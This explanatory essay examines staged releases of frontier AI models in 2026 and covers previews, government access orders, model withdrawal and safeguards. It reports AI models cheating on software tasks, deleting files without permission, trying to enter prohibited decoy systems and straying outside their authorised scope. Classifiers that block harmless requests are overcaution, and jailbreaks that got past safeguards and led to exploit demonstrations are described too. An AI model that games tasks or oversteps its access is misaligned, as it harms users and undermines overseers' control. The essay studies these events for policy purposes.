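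Before the launch, outsiders in a bounty programme tested the safeguards for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past them for a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report that American authorities raised no objection when Anthropic told them of the planned release.

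Three days later the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, and that the model had then identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one.

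Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

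Anthropic learned of the weakness and added a new classifier only after it had opened the model to the public. If its account is right, the weakness added little danger, and the classifier mattered mostly because it helped get the model back online. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6 Sol

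OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June at the government's request. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The Information reported a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Twenty partners initially had access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack.

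OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. It had already spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

Even so, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity "within hours" in tests before the public release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI says it dealt with them before that release. METR caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to *AISN #76*. That finding did not prevent the release. Specialist testers made both findings and could have done so without any customers using the model.

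Altman had told staff to expect a wider release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well, and it came after 13 days. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports that the Commerce Department approved it after further government testing. The test results may have been good enough to keep to the schedule, or meeting the schedule may have mattered more. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI had published a pass mark beforehand.

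After the public release, several users reported that the model had deleted files without permission. An OpenAI employee said such incidents were very rare and resulted from unsafe configurations. A short preview would easily miss failures like these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 partners each ran 1,000 sessions a day for 13 days and nothing went wrong. By the earlier calculation, the failure rate could still be as high as

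3 / (20 × 1,000 × 13) ≈ 1 in 87,000

On a service that handles ten million sessions a day, that would be about 115 failures a day.

### Decisions before anyone outside had access

OpenAI made bigger changes because of what it learned inside the company. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) links the two-week halt to the early evidence about Astra and to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

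By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI therefore limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the additional safety work was meant to prevent misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model.

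The documents thus support two reasons for staging Astra's release. The first is to learn from internal tests, which changed what OpenAI released. The second is to guard against misuse, which is the main purpose of the remaining restriction. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

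The same article reports a test of whether models would enter prohibited systems when a task was difficult. Astra stayed within its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests. OpenAI ran those tests without the safeguards in customers' sessions, which may well stop such attempts in ordinary use. But the result appeared nearly eight weeks after OpenAI released Sol to the public, so people outside the company did not have it when deciding whether to rely on the model.

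GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that what a developer learns from testing can change a release decision. OpenAI had planned a public release for October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The review is hard to dismiss as a formality because OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market. OpenAI also paused the long-running model after failures inside the company.

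These cases suggest that internal testing and internal deployment led to more changes than the limited previews did. The cases do not show how often companies go ahead despite a bad result, because companies have less reason to publicise such decisions.

Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google restricted initial access to the model. A developer could restrict access for any of the three reasons, so the restriction alone is not evidence that Google used it to learn about the model.

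### Stages that do not end

Anthropic has since released two more Mythos models without opening either to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can use the latest. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. OpenAI said it likewise planned to keep the most sensitive capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders after the public release.

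In these cases, the limited preview has become a lasting division between groups of users. That can be sensible if a capability helps defenders but would be dangerous if others had it. It differs from a staged release in which each group's experience informs the decision about the next group, because most users will never receive the version the vetted group tests.

### Switching a model off

The suspension of Fable 5 was the best test in 2026 of whether a developer can withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access for all users of the model, which it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". A developer can evidently switch off a model at that scale when the model runs on the developer's own servers or those of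 its partners.

The withdrawal was probably easier than most would be, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and customers could return to Opus 4.8. After a year of use, a bank might have rebuilt its loan procedures around the model and no longer have enough officers to work without it. A sudden withdrawal would then harm loan applicants as well as the bank. Even in June, some defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, although Anthropic's other models remained available.

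Anthropic withdrew the model to comply with an order it disagreed with, so the episode also doesn't show that it would have done so on its own judgement. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. OpenAI's reversal of the 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is better evidence that a company may withdraw a product voluntarily, though OpenAI had the previous version ready.

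A rule agreed in advance could make such decisions less arbitrary. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose scoring each method of bypassing a safeguard on four points: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the weakness Amazon found would score low on the first point. Developers would be judging their own failures, so the scores would be more credible if someone else assigned them.

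Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the demonstration from Amazon's report. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, is known for publishing its models' weights, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are in circulation. For that one narrow ability, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit attackers, who could use other models.

### How long a restriction can hold

A restriction on one model holds back a capability only until another developer offers it without the restriction. Less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI and the US government regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos, according to a source quoted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). Publicly, OpenAI claimed only that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also restricted its model at first, so the release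 did not immediately give attackers the same ability.

Models with published weights were further behind. The Center for AI Safety noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in the summer but generally did not match Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In late September, the leading open-weight models scored between 44 and 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. It is hard to tell from these scores how many months behind the open-weight models were, and a model that is weaker overall could still catch up in cybersecurity.

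In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, or 8 to 14 months after Mythos Preview appeared. If the forecast is right, defenders have to repair F flaws in L months, at an average rate of

repairs per month = F / L

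Repairing the first 10,000 flaws in the remaining time would require about 1,670 repairs a month if that time is 6 months, or 830 if it is 12, assuming nobody had repaired any by June. The 150 or so new partners will find more. If each finds as many as the first 50 did on average, the total will rise to 40,000, and the required rate to between about 3,300 and 6,700 a month. The head start could therefore run out before the repairs are finished, even if the restriction works perfectly.

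A rival's release can make a head start worthless, but what a developer learns about its own model remains useful. If another company published an equally capable model, OpenAI would still need to know whether Astra stays within its instructions.

### Who gets in first

The first users of these models did not represent the general public. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software and required the second group to meet its security standards. Developers can hire people to simulate attacks by hostile users, as OpenAI did with Sol. This helps them anticipate deliberate misuse, but it helps much less with accidents such as deleted files, which depend on how ordinary people set up their computers.

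Selective access can also favour large companies. JPMorganChase was among the launch partners, while most small banks had to wait, even though criminals attack them too. Anthropic can reply that its second group covered more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, and that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small banks.

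This is a fair defence of a head start in repairing shared software, but the head start doesn't help an organisation repair software that only it uses. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 partners in June made up about one in a thousand of them.

The objection is more serious when a government chooses the customers. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear that, without published criteria or an appeal process, officials could discriminate between companies. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government about its moves, according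 to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026).

Some critics accept the power but object to how the government used it. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that favours AI safety, told Gold that a government may properly recall a dangerous model. But he called the approach to Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". A source told Axios that officials wanted to be sure such powerful models had adequate safeguards. That concern could justify acting before the framework under the June executive order was ready, but it does not explain why companies could not know the criteria.

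Anthropic's newer programmes are an improvement in one respect, because security teams and life scientists can apply instead of waiting for an invitation. A preview that included small banks, schools and people with old computers would be fairer than one confined to large technology companies, and would give the developer better evidence of how the model will behave after general release.

### Pressure to shorten a stage

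A company that restricts its best model loses sales, and its rivals may not wait. In less than three months, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class to releasing such a model publicly, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. The last step looks especially fast. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built the highly robust safeguards that general access would need. On 9 June it declared its own safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5.

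The two statements are compatible if Anthropic was close to finishing its safeguards on 2 June. But outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards reached the standard that week or the company accepted a lower one. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if its safeguards were too broad.

It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so much of the burden of the rushed launch would fall on users, as refusals and weaker answers. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra. The model refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in one cybersecurity evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may also refuse legitimate work, as Fortune (2026) reports. A cautious filter is a reasonable way to release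 a model sooner when the danger comes from particular requests. It helps less when a model oversteps its instructions during a harmless task, because the filter has no reason to block the request.

Some sceptics suspect that restricting a model can also serve a company's commercial interests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's publicity for Mythos Preview, which few people could use, with OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 in 2019. A company can benefit when people hear that its product is too powerful to sell. But The Decoder reports that independent groups confirmed some of the model's risks. The flaws that partners found in their own software are also hard to explain as advertising.

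Long stages also have drawbacks. OpenAI complained that government control over access to Sol kept the best tools from developers, companies and cyberdefenders. A fixed minimum length would be a crude remedy because it would delay a well-tested model for as long as a poorly tested one. Before a preview begins, a developer could instead publish how many sessions it needs, which failures it will look for and what result would make it delay the general release. Customers and regulators could then check whether it had kept to those terms when it released the model to everyone.
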